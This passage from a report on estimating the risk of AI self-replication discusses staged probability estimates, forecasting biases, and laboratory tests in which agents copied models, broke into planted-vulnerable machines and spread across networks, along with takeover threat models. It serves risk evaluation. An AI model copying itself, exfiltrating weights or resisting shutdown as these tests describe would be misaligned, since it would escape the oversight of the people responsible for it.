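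A single stage can also have alternative routes. Zhou and Freeman describe a replicator that could either carry its weights or download them again. Suppose each of four stages has two independent routes, and each route has a 50% chance of working. The agent then passes each stage 75% of the time and completes all four about 32% of the time, compared with 6.25% if each stage had only one route.

The agent gets all of that benefit only if it can switch freely at every stage. If it had to commit to one of two separate chains at the start, and could try the other only after the first failed, its chance of success would be about 12%.

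### Counting overlapping routes as separate

An analyst who counts every alternative route can overestimate the total probability. In the example with two ways through each stage, there are 16 possible combinations, each with a 6.25% chance of success. Adding those chances gives 100%, and treating the combinations as independent gives 64%. The correct answer is still 32%, because the combinations share steps. For example, if both ways of keeping a copy running fail, all 16 combinations fail.

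The error is larger when every route passes through the same difficult stage. Suppose there are ten ways into a network, each with a 90% chance of working, but the agent then has only a 2% chance of keeping a copy running, whichever way it got in. Each route has a 1.8% chance overall. Adding the ten gives 18%, but the true figure can't be higher than 2%.

Using several different AI agents is another way to add routes, but their successes overlap too. In the software-repair tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the three leading agents solved 198, 197 and 193 of the 250 tasks at least once. If their successes had been independent, all three would have failed on only two or three tasks, but they all failed on 24. Together they solved 226 tasks, which is 28 more than the best agent alone. Adding the study's other eight agents raised the total only to 230.

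The chance that at least one of the listed routes succeeds is never higher than the sum of their individual chances, however the routes are related. An evaluator can therefore use the sum as a cautious upper limit, but it can be a poor best guess. With ten routes that each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10% if they are independent, but only 1% if they all depend on the same flaw.

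## How people misjudge a chain of stages

Evaluators can't measure every number in a replication estimate. No one can test an agent thousands of times against real companies' security staff, for example, so an analyst who needs the chance that a copy goes unnoticed for a month will probably have to ask an expert or guess. People make predictable mistakes when they judge a chain of events, and some of these mistakes make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

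### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, described a way of making almost any event look improbable, which he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists the stages leading to the event, gives each one a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky attributes the small number to three mistakes.

The main mistake is failing to condition on earlier stages. The probability of a late stage should be estimated for a world where every earlier stage has succeeded, but people tend to use the probability that seems right today. Even people who know this rarely adjust their estimates enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it would.

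People also overlook alternative routes, so they count optional steps as necessary. They prefer middling probabilities to ones near 100%, and the resulting error grows with every stage they add. An analyst who never gives a stage more than 90% can't give an event more than 35% after splitting it into ten stages, or 12% after twenty. If the right figure for each of those twenty stages is 99%, the event's probability is 82%. A sceptic who wants a low estimate therefore has a reason to keep adding stages.

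### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6%, close to the 2% that Silver published.

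Trump's win alone proves little, since one in 50 events with a 2% chance should happen. Yudkowsky relies more on the state of the race in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. A 50% chance at each of the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, gave him 74%. Yudkowsky estimates that this implied roughly 90% for accumulating the delegates and 80% for winning the convention. Few forecasters would have given such high figures in advance.

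The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. A probability that assumes four successes covers every way Trump could have achieved them, including narrowly, while the bettors knew how he had done it. But Silver's estimate had also risen more than the 50% figures implied. Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that Silver put Trump's chances at 12% or 13% in early January. Iowa and New Hampshire had not yet voted, so Trump had passed at most two stages, and a 50% chance at each of the other four gives about 6%.

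A small doubt about a forecast can greatly change the estimated chance of passing the later stages. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a hypothetical candidate is ordinary and has a 48% chance of passing each of six stages. The forecaster leaves a 5% chance that the candidate is exceptionally strong and has a 90% chance at each stage. The weighted average gives the candidate a 50% chance of passing the first stage. After four successes, the forecaster should think there is a 39% chance that the candidate is strong and a 46% chance that it will pass the last two stages, compared with the 25% found by multiplying 50% by 50%. At the outset, the chance of passing all six is 3.8%, more than double the 1.6% found by multiplying six 50% chances together, and most of that 3.8% comes from the possibility that the candidate is strong.

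"We didn't just get unlucky," Silver wrote in a post-mortem quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He admitted that his early odds had not come from a statistical model, and Sam Wang (2016) agreed with that diagnosis in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Silver by then thought he should have started at 10–12%. Six stages at 69% each would give about 11%, so raising each stage from 50% to 69% would account for the whole correction. We can't tell from one election which figure was better for any given stage.

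### In defence of multiplying

Multiplying stage probabilities isn't a fallacy in itself, because the probability of any chain of events equals the product of the conditional probabilities of its stages. If the answer is wrong, either some of the probabilities are wrong or some of the listed stages aren't necessary. Some commenters under Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. A critic should be able to say which stage is optional or which conditional probability is too low.

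Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that the probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, the chance that the cryonics company went out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. Kaufman had also considered other routes and found none that mattered. The estimate assumed that scientists would scan the brain and run it on a computer, and Kaufman gave reviving the original body a chance of less than 0.1%. Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would be high enough to sign up, so the estimate was not a sceptic's attempt to reach a low number.

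Kaufman admitted and later corrected one mistake in an earlier version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. To catch this sort of error, Kaufman suggests comparing the parts with the whole. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a war with Russia, 50% to a war with China, and only 50% to any war at all has contradicted themselves, unless they think the two wars would only happen together.

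One commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman's cryonics estimate still didn't adjust the later probabilities enough for success at the earlier stages. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds at most of the later stages. The estimate involved about 30 probabilities, and the commenter doubted that Kaufman had traced all these effects. Kaufman accepts that it is very hard to reason as if you had already seen the earlier stages succeed, and calls this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

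Even good forecasters find it hard to estimate the probability of a later stage on the assumption that the agent has passed the earlier ones. A person's estimates for different stages tend to come from the same few general beliefs, such as that complicated plans usually fail or that security teams are mostly competent. If an agent passed two stages that an analyst expected it to fail, those beliefs would probably be wrong, and the analyst should raise the later probabilities too. But an analyst who only imagines the agent passing those stages is likely to picture a lucky break and leave the beliefs unchanged.

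Disagreement adds to the problem. Suppose a colleague had predicted that the agent would pass both stages. If it did, that would be evidence that the colleague was right about the remaining stages too, even if the analyst had no idea how the colleague reached those predictions. When estimating the remaining stages, the analyst would therefore have to imagine that success and move towards the colleague's numbers without understanding them. Analysts could plausibly fail to do this, which would make their staged estimates too low, but we can't tell from this how low.

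Kaufman still recommends staged estimates, because they make people think through the steps and help them avoid overoptimistic plans. He gives the example of conversion funnels, the steps a customer goes through between, say, seeing an advertisement and buying the product. Businesses estimate the share of people who complete each step and multiply, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can get the conditional probabilities that the exact rule needs by counting how many of the people who reached each step completed it, while analysts of autonomous replication have no such records.

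For one-off events, the evidence in this dispute is mostly anecdotal. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted a Facebook discussion in which a forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a research project, recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. Those forecasters may have done well for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the stages helped. A better test would have the same people forecast many events with and without stages, then compare the results. Yudkowsky had given only two examples of success or failure, so Kaufman asked for more.

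### Carlsmith's six premises

The same dispute came up over an estimate of a different AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. An AI system could replicate autonomously without causing such a catastrophe, so none of the figures below is an estimate of replication risk.

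| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
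| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith anticipated the objections, warning that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, that adding premises tends to lower the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. For the last reason, Carlsmith treated the 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. But Carlsmith also noted that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true for it to work.

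As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. Their probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith, already used to thinking in terms of six premises, doubted that this removed much bias. The result was much more sensitive to the probabilities than to the number of premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If all six premises had the same probability, 61% for each would give 5%, and 68% for each would give 10%. It is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to show that the probability of one of these premises is 68% rather than 61%.

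Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n premises will end up near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate falls between them.

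Soares also tried the method on his own beliefs. His quick estimates multiplied to 77% for the three-premise version but 69% for the six-premise version. He took the difference as a sign that he had also failed to condition enough.

As a remedy, Soares proposes breaking up the opposite conclusion in the same way. In his example, humanity can survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, if it is fairly easy to make AI systems do what people intend, and if researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. A cautious person might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the chance of survival only 22.5%. The same caution can therefore make either disaster or survival look unlikely, depending on which one the analyst splits into stages.

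In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith points out that humanity might survive without all three of those conditions. But some events do require many separate things to happen. Carlsmith's example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. An analyst has to work out which kind of event they are dealing with, and a rule against long lists won't help with that. Carlsmith also suggests making a shared cause a separate premise. In the Trump case, a forecaster could first estimate how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then estimate the chance of the nomination with and without that advantage.

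Carlsmith conceded that the fifth premise might need a higher probability, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to take over. But the number of premises probably explains little of the gap between the two estimates. Going from six premises to three raised Soares's answer by a factor of 1.1, while Soares's 77% is about 15 times Carlsmith's 5%. Soares agrees that they differ mainly about AI itself. The number of premises may matter more for people who are less certain, because Soares gave almost every premise at least 90%, and multiplying by probabilities that high barely lowers the product.

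### Branches missing from a fault tree

Yudkowsky's warning about overlooked routes has some experimental support. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published two years earlier. They showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

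Other participants saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. If they had accounted for the omission, they would have moved the missing branches' share into "other". The researchers calculated how large "other" should have been by adding the shares that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "other".

| Participants and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other", if people had adjusted fully |
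|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave "other" about a third of the share it should have had, and the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, gave it about half. The experiment included only 29 mechanics, so it is weak evidence about how much experience helps. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

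The experiment doesn't show how often cars actually fail for each reason, because it uses the answers of people who saw the full tree as its standard. Those people may have overestimated the branches they saw. The instructions described the listed causes as "major deficiencies", so people with a pruned tree could reasonably have assumed that anything missing was minor, even though the instructions warned that the list was probably incomplete.

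In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a fault tree with branches removed also judged a car less likely to fail to start overall. This result is more worrying for an analyst of replication, because reviewers may not notice a missing route and may accept a total that is too low. For example, the tree might include a system breaking into computers but not renting them. Adding a branch labelled "other routes" is unlikely to fix this, because reviewers will probably assign it too low a probability.

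### Detailed descriptions seem more likely

Splitting an event into different ways it could happen tends to raise its estimated probability. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the original car study, reports that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. People also tend to give a higher probability to "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to "death from natural causes", though both descriptions cover the same deaths. Psychologists call this unpacking and developed support theory to explain it. According to the theory, people judge the description they are given, and a more detailed description brings to mind more reasons to expect the event.

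When people judge the probability of each possibility separately, their answers often add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. An analyst who estimates ten routes to replication one at a time and adds the results could overestimate the risk, even if the routes do not overlap. The analyst could also underestimate the risk from one route by splitting it into ten stages and multiplying their probabilities.

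The conjunction fallacy also makes estimates too high. It is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible because whenever both happen, each one happens. A detailed story can seem more believable than a vague one. For example, someone might think "an AI system steals a password and copies itself to another company's servers" is more likely than "an AI system copies itself to another company's servers", because the password makes the event easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, found this mistake among both experts and lay people, including in political forecasts. People made it even when they judged both descriptions themselves.

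Multiplying stage probabilities protects against the conjunction fallacy, because the product can't be higher than the probability of any stage. Experts who follow Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use staged estimates lose this protection when they judge a vivid account of replication as a whole.

### Do people avoid probabilities near 100%?

Yudkowsky and Soares both assume that people are too reluctant to give a stage a very high probability. Experiments on confidence have often found that people are too willing to give high ones. Slovic and colleagues asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 (about 99% sure), they were right only 73% of the time. At a million to one, they were right 90% of the time. They gave odds above 50 to 1 for more than half of their answers.

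Yudkowsky is especially worried about people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence, because they may be afraid to give a high probability even when it is correct. In a second experiment, Slovic and colleagues gave 40 people a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds and urged them to match their odds to how often they would be right. This made people more cautious, and they gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on only about a third of the questions. They were still overconfident, because they were right on only 83% of those questions, when the odds implied at least 98%.

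Experts can be overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

Overconfidence at every stage could make the product far too high. If an expert gives each of six stages a 99% chance but the right figure is 73%, the expert's product is 94% and the correct one is 15%. But forecasting a long chain of events is not much like answering quiz questions about causes of death. Someone who readily gives odds of 100 to 1 on a quiz answer may still hesitate to say that a complicated plan has a 99% chance of passing its next stage. An analyst therefore can't safely assume that experts' stage probabilities will be too high, or that they will be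 too low.

### Which way the errors push

| Mistake | Usual effect on the estimate | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditioning enough on earlier success | Too low | In the Trump case, 25% against a market price of 74% |
| Avoiding probabilities near 100% | Too low, especially with many stages | Soares's estimate fell from 77% to 69% when the list grew from three premises to six |
| Overlooking routes | Too low | In the car experiment, "other" got between about a third and a half of its expected share |
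| Overconfidence that stages will succeed | Too high | Answers given 100 to 1 odds were right 73% of the time |
| Adding up separate judgements of many routes | Too high | The direction is well supported, but the size varies with the question |
| Judging a vivid story as a whole | Too high | The same |

None of these figures comes from an estimate of replication risk. The Trump figures come from one election, and Soares's come from one person, who made both estimates quickly. There is therefore little basis for multiplying every staged estimate by a standard correction. Doing so could also worsen the estimate of an expert who has already conditioned carefully.

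A more useful check is to estimate the probability of the whole event separately and, if it differs from the product of the stages, look for the reason. Suppose an analyst thinks a system has a 20% chance of replicating in some setting but gives each of four stages 50%, for a product of 6.25%. The stages would need to average about 67% to match the 20%. The analyst can then go through the stages in order, asking how the system would have reached each one and whether a system able to get that far would have only an even chance of passing it. If 50% still seems right at every stage and there are no other routes to replication, the 20% was probably too high.

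## Comparing stage scores with tests of the whole process

Researchers can check a product of stage probabilities by having a system attempt the whole process many times and counting its successes. This is a stronger check than a guess about the whole event, because the same person usually supplies both the guess and the product. If a system scores 50% on each of four stages, the product predicts that it will complete about six of every 100 full runs. Researchers have made comparisons like this for ordinary agent tasks. For replication, they have published stage scores and a few results from complete runs, but the two mostly come from different models in different settings.

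### Worse performance inside a larger task

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on a whole task with the performance predicted from their results on its parts. They wanted to know how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal, so they first had to measure those abilities.

The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were typically off by about 10%, so it helped to average several measurements. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors.

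They then simulated 10,000 runs of the tower task. In each run, they estimated every block's height by adding an error drawn from that record to its true height, picked the two blocks with the highest estimates, and noted the true height of the resulting tower. The average of these heights is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the tower task as it does when it only has to measure.

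In the other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers while the simulation sometimes replaced their actions with random ones, or do both and also measure the blocks. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task, subtask and number of blocks. A model scored 1 if it did as well as its subtask results predicted and 0 if it did no better than random choices. As a hypothetical example, if random choices built towers averaging 15 cm and the prediction was 18 cm, a model that averaged 17 cm would score 0.67.

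Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. All eight models took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built poor towers without taking any more.

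The shortfall varied too much for an evaluator to correct it with a standard adjustment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built the towers as well during the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building in isolation, but in the larger task they did no better than the other models. Several models did as well as predicted when they only had to divide the blocks, without measuring or building anything.

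A larger task also gives a model more text to keep track of, which could explain the drop. To test this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause of the drop. Evaluators who test all the stages of replication in one session, but tell the agent when to start each one, could therefore still overestimate how well it would do alone.

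The models are old and the tasks are very small. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the simulation's replies, and dropped runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. Even so, a modest loss at each stage would matter in a long process. If an agent's success rate at each of four stages fell from 90% in separate tests to 80% in a full run, its chance of completing all four would fall from 66% to 41%.

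In the milestone experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were too low because agents often reached the right answer by a route the researchers hadn't listed. Within a single process, an agent could do stages less carefully than in separate tests but also find ways around some of them.

### Do errors build up at a constant rate?

Other evidence comes from METR's tests of agents on tasks that take skilled people anything from a few seconds to many hours. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the results fit fairly well with a very simple model in which each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. In this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6.25% of four-hour tasks.

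That last figure is the product estimate for four stages at 50% each. Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, multiplying is roughly right on average, at least for tasks like METR's. Ord said it was unknown whether this model would fit other kinds of task.

A constant failure rate doesn't fit exactly. It implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, but in METR's own curves it is closer to a fifth. The difference is partly due to the type of curve METR chose, but it suggests that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than they would at a constant rate.

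One possible reason is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's chance of getting through each hour of work is 25% in half of all tasks and 75% in the other half. Its average for one-hour tasks is 50%, the same as for an agent with a constant 50% chance per hour, but the two differ on longer tasks:

| Length of task | 50% chance per hour in every task | 25% in half the tasks, 75% in the rest |
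|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 6.25% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% |

For the eight-hour tasks, multiplying the hourly average gives an answer about 13 times too low, because a task's difficulty is a common cause that affects all of its hours.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also from 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that errors built up faster than a constant error rate would predict. They asked models to keep a running total over many steps and supplied the numbers and the method, so each step was easy. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

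Small declines like this compound. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each of 100 steps has a 37% chance of getting them all right. If its accuracy falls steadily from 99% to 97% over those steps, the chance is about 13%.

But if any mistake ends the attempt, an agent that reaches a later stage has made no mistakes that could mislead it. Earlier mistakes matter more when an agent can pass a stage without fixing them, and a test that starts the next stage from a clean prepared state would miss their effect.

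### Systems that copied themselves in a laboratory

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the whole process at Fudan University. An AI system had to create a running copy of itself on another computer that it had permission to use. The copy had to include both the model and the scaffold, have the same functions as the original, and keep working without it.

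The researchers combined 32 downloadable models with one scaffold and gave each resulting system ten trials. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the two best each succeeded seven times. A system built on a model with about 15 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

The test left out most of what would make replication difficult outside a laboratory. The researchers supplied the credentials the systems needed and a target computer powerful enough to run the copy. The original and the target were isolated compartments on one physical server, and the system already had access to the model's weights. A trial counted as a success if the copied model and scaffold were running and the copy answered a greeting. The system had to notice that some necessary software was missing and install it, but it didn't have to find a target, break into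 it or keep the copy running for long.

In further trials, the researchers gave some systems less suitable target computers or told them to avoid being shut down. Some attempts succeeded in each case.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. A system that failed all ten could still have a success rate of up to 26%, so more than 11 of the 32 systems may have been able to replicate occasionally.

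Pan and colleagues saw no successes from models that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability. Above that score, success rates rose with ability. Multiplying stage probabilities would produce a similar pattern. If a process has eight steps, raising the success rate at each from 70% to 90% raises the product from 6% to 43%. An agent's success at the whole process can therefore seem to appear suddenly even if the agent improves gradually at every step.

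OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested stronger models on separate parts of replication and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests didn't get the models' best performance, partly because of the scaffolds used. This is possible, but the companies also used different tasks. For example, DeepMind's agent had to deal with a commercial cloud service, while the Fudan systems used a simplified version on a local network. A weaker model's success in an easier setting doesn't show that the companies' stage scores were wrong for their own tasks.

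Palisade Research's May 2026 test included breaking into computers. According to Euronews (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba did this, copied themselves and used the new copies to attack further machines. Live in the Future gives a success rate of 81% for one of Anthropic's models. Outside researchers don't have access to the weights of Anthropic's models, so that model can't have copied its own weights.

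The target computers had processors suitable for running a model and security flaws that Palisade had planted, which a competent administrator would have fixed. The agents had instructions to replicate, and the software carried out their commands without human approval. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the result would carry over to a monitored company network, where moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights would look suspicious. The size of the transfer is less of an obstacle for small models.

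Some published figures for the whole process seem to have been calculated rather than counted. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, put the success rate of a full attack in a study of an AI worm (a program that spreads from one computer to the next) at about 37%. Clark appears to have worked this out from the success rates of the separate steps. The study described single attempts as fragile but the worm as resilient, presumably because it could keep trying. Even if 37% is right for one attempt, we can't tell from it how far such a worm would spread.

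### Anthropic's test on eight machines

Zhou and Freeman's study, published on 12 October 2026, includes both results for separate steps and a test of the whole process. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the full test used a closed-off network of eight cloud computers set up to imitate Android devices. An agent had to spread a working model from one machine to the others.

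GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only downloadable model tested that completed the full cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that it reached seven in the other trial.

The success rate is therefore 80% if a trial succeeds only by reaching every machine, but 98% if we count the machines reached (39 of a possible 40). The first figure is very uncertain because there were only five trials, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

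Small models had trouble combining the steps, which is the kind of shortfall that Everitt and colleagues measured with blocks, but it isn't clear how large the shortfall was here. To tell whether multiplication would have predicted it, we would need each small model's success rate at every step on these eight machines. A model that succeeds 70% of the time at each of four steps should fail about three full runs in four, even if combining the steps causes no extra trouble.

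The researchers made the test easier in two important ways. The machines accepted connections without a login, and GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. According to 量子位, GLM-5.2 copied a different model, with 8 billion parameters, onto the devices. This wasn't self-replication by the definition that Pan and colleagues used, since the copies couldn't do what GLM-5.2 did. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the study's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

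Other parts of the study used different models, such as the 9-billion-parameter one in the hardware test. A 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 ran across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, but people had split it up and installed it. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

Multiplying the results of these experiments would be a mistake. GLM-5.2 could manage the spread but was too big for the devices, and the models that were small enough couldn't manage it. Multiplying the best score at each step would therefore give an estimate for a system with the abilities of a large model and the size of a small one.

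Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Notes from earlier copies may also help. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An evaluator who tested only the first generation would have used 45% for that stage in every generation.

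### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. Nolan lists some of the reasons: the researchers' own software started the agents, the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines needed no login. Kurtzer concluded that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register made similar objections. It also reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

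Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself and that the test gives little evidence about whether the model could break into a protected device. The complaint about instructions is weaker, because the test measured ability rather than propensity, and a person could give a real agent the same instructions.

The researchers treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success because they removed the login. That is reasonable for GLM-5.2 attacking this kind of device in this way, but the bound doesn't apply to a better model, or to the same model with a better scaffold or another route of attack. An upper bound near 80% also rules out very little, so the test doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would succeed on protected devices.

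The failures of the small models are more informative. A model that can't complete the process on undefended systems is unlikely to complete it on defended ones. The study's warning is about small models, so it depends on a forecast that they will improve, which the four successful trials can't confirm.

### Why two studies seem to disagree

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory. They then combined these judgements with the direction of each study's findings.

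The reviewers assessed two studies of replication. They rated the evidence from Pan and colleagues "weakly plausible", meaning weak support for the idea that current systems can replicate, and RepliBench "weakly implausible", meaning weak evidence against it. They gave both studies the same marks for quality, judging each a reasonable measure of replication but urging caution about how much it covered and whether it would apply in the real world. Because the two studies pointed in opposite directions, the reviewers followed their rules and rated replication "speculative" overall.

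These ratings describe the evidence and aren't probabilities. "Speculative" doesn't mean that replication is unlikely, so we can't treat it as a low probability in a calculation.

The two studies contradict each other less than the ratings suggest. Uuk and colleagues note that RepliBench covers many separate tasks, while the Fudan test combines fewer tasks into one process. In the Fudan test, some systems could carry out the whole copying process when they had access to everything they needed. The models tested in RepliBench had trouble with several things the Fudan test left out, such as getting model weights out of a secure environment and setting up a lasting deployment.

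A system could easily do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose a system makes a working copy 70% of the time once it has its weights and a computer, but has only a 5% chance of getting guarded weights. One study would report 70% and the other 5%, and the system's chance of doing both is at most 5%.

RepliBench, a benchmark created by Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI, also has a mixed summary: current models were not a credible threat, but they succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

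The review searched for studies only up to August 2025, so it doesn't assess the Palisade or Anthropic tests. If the reviewers gave those tests the same rating as the Fudan test, three studies would support replication being plausible and one wouldn't, and the review's rules could move replication up to "weakly plausible". The reviewers might not include both tests, since they mostly excluded blog posts. Counting studies for and against is a poor way to combine results about different parts of a process. For example, a hundred tests in which a system copies itself with supplied credentials wouldn't show whether it could get past a security team.

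Uuk and colleagues also refused to combine their eight ratings into one estimate for loss of control. They write that the properties may all be necessary, but nobody knows whether having all of them would be enough, and no validated model shows how they combine. They add that treating the properties as independent could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. An evaluator who multiplies stage scores for replication also needs a validated model of how the stages combine, and would validate it by comparing its predictions with complete runs.

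### What a fair test would need

A fair test of the product estimate would use one varied set of machines and keep the model, scaffold, budget, defences and retry rule the same throughout. The evaluator would test each stage separately from prepared starting points, multiply the scores and record the prediction. The system would then attempt the whole process.

The evaluator should count successes by both a strict rule and an outcome rule, as Højmark and colleagues did. If only the strict count matched the prediction, the error would be in the list of stages. If neither count matched, the stage scores or the assumption of independence would be a more likely cause.

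Such a test would also need many full runs. Suppose the predicted success rate is 6.25% and the true rate is 12.5%. Twenty runs would produce an average of 1.25 successes at the predicted rate and 2.5 at the true rate, which is too small a difference to detect. With 100 runs, the averages would be 6.25 and 12.5, but an evaluator using the usual 5% significance threshold would still miss the difference more than a quarter of the time.

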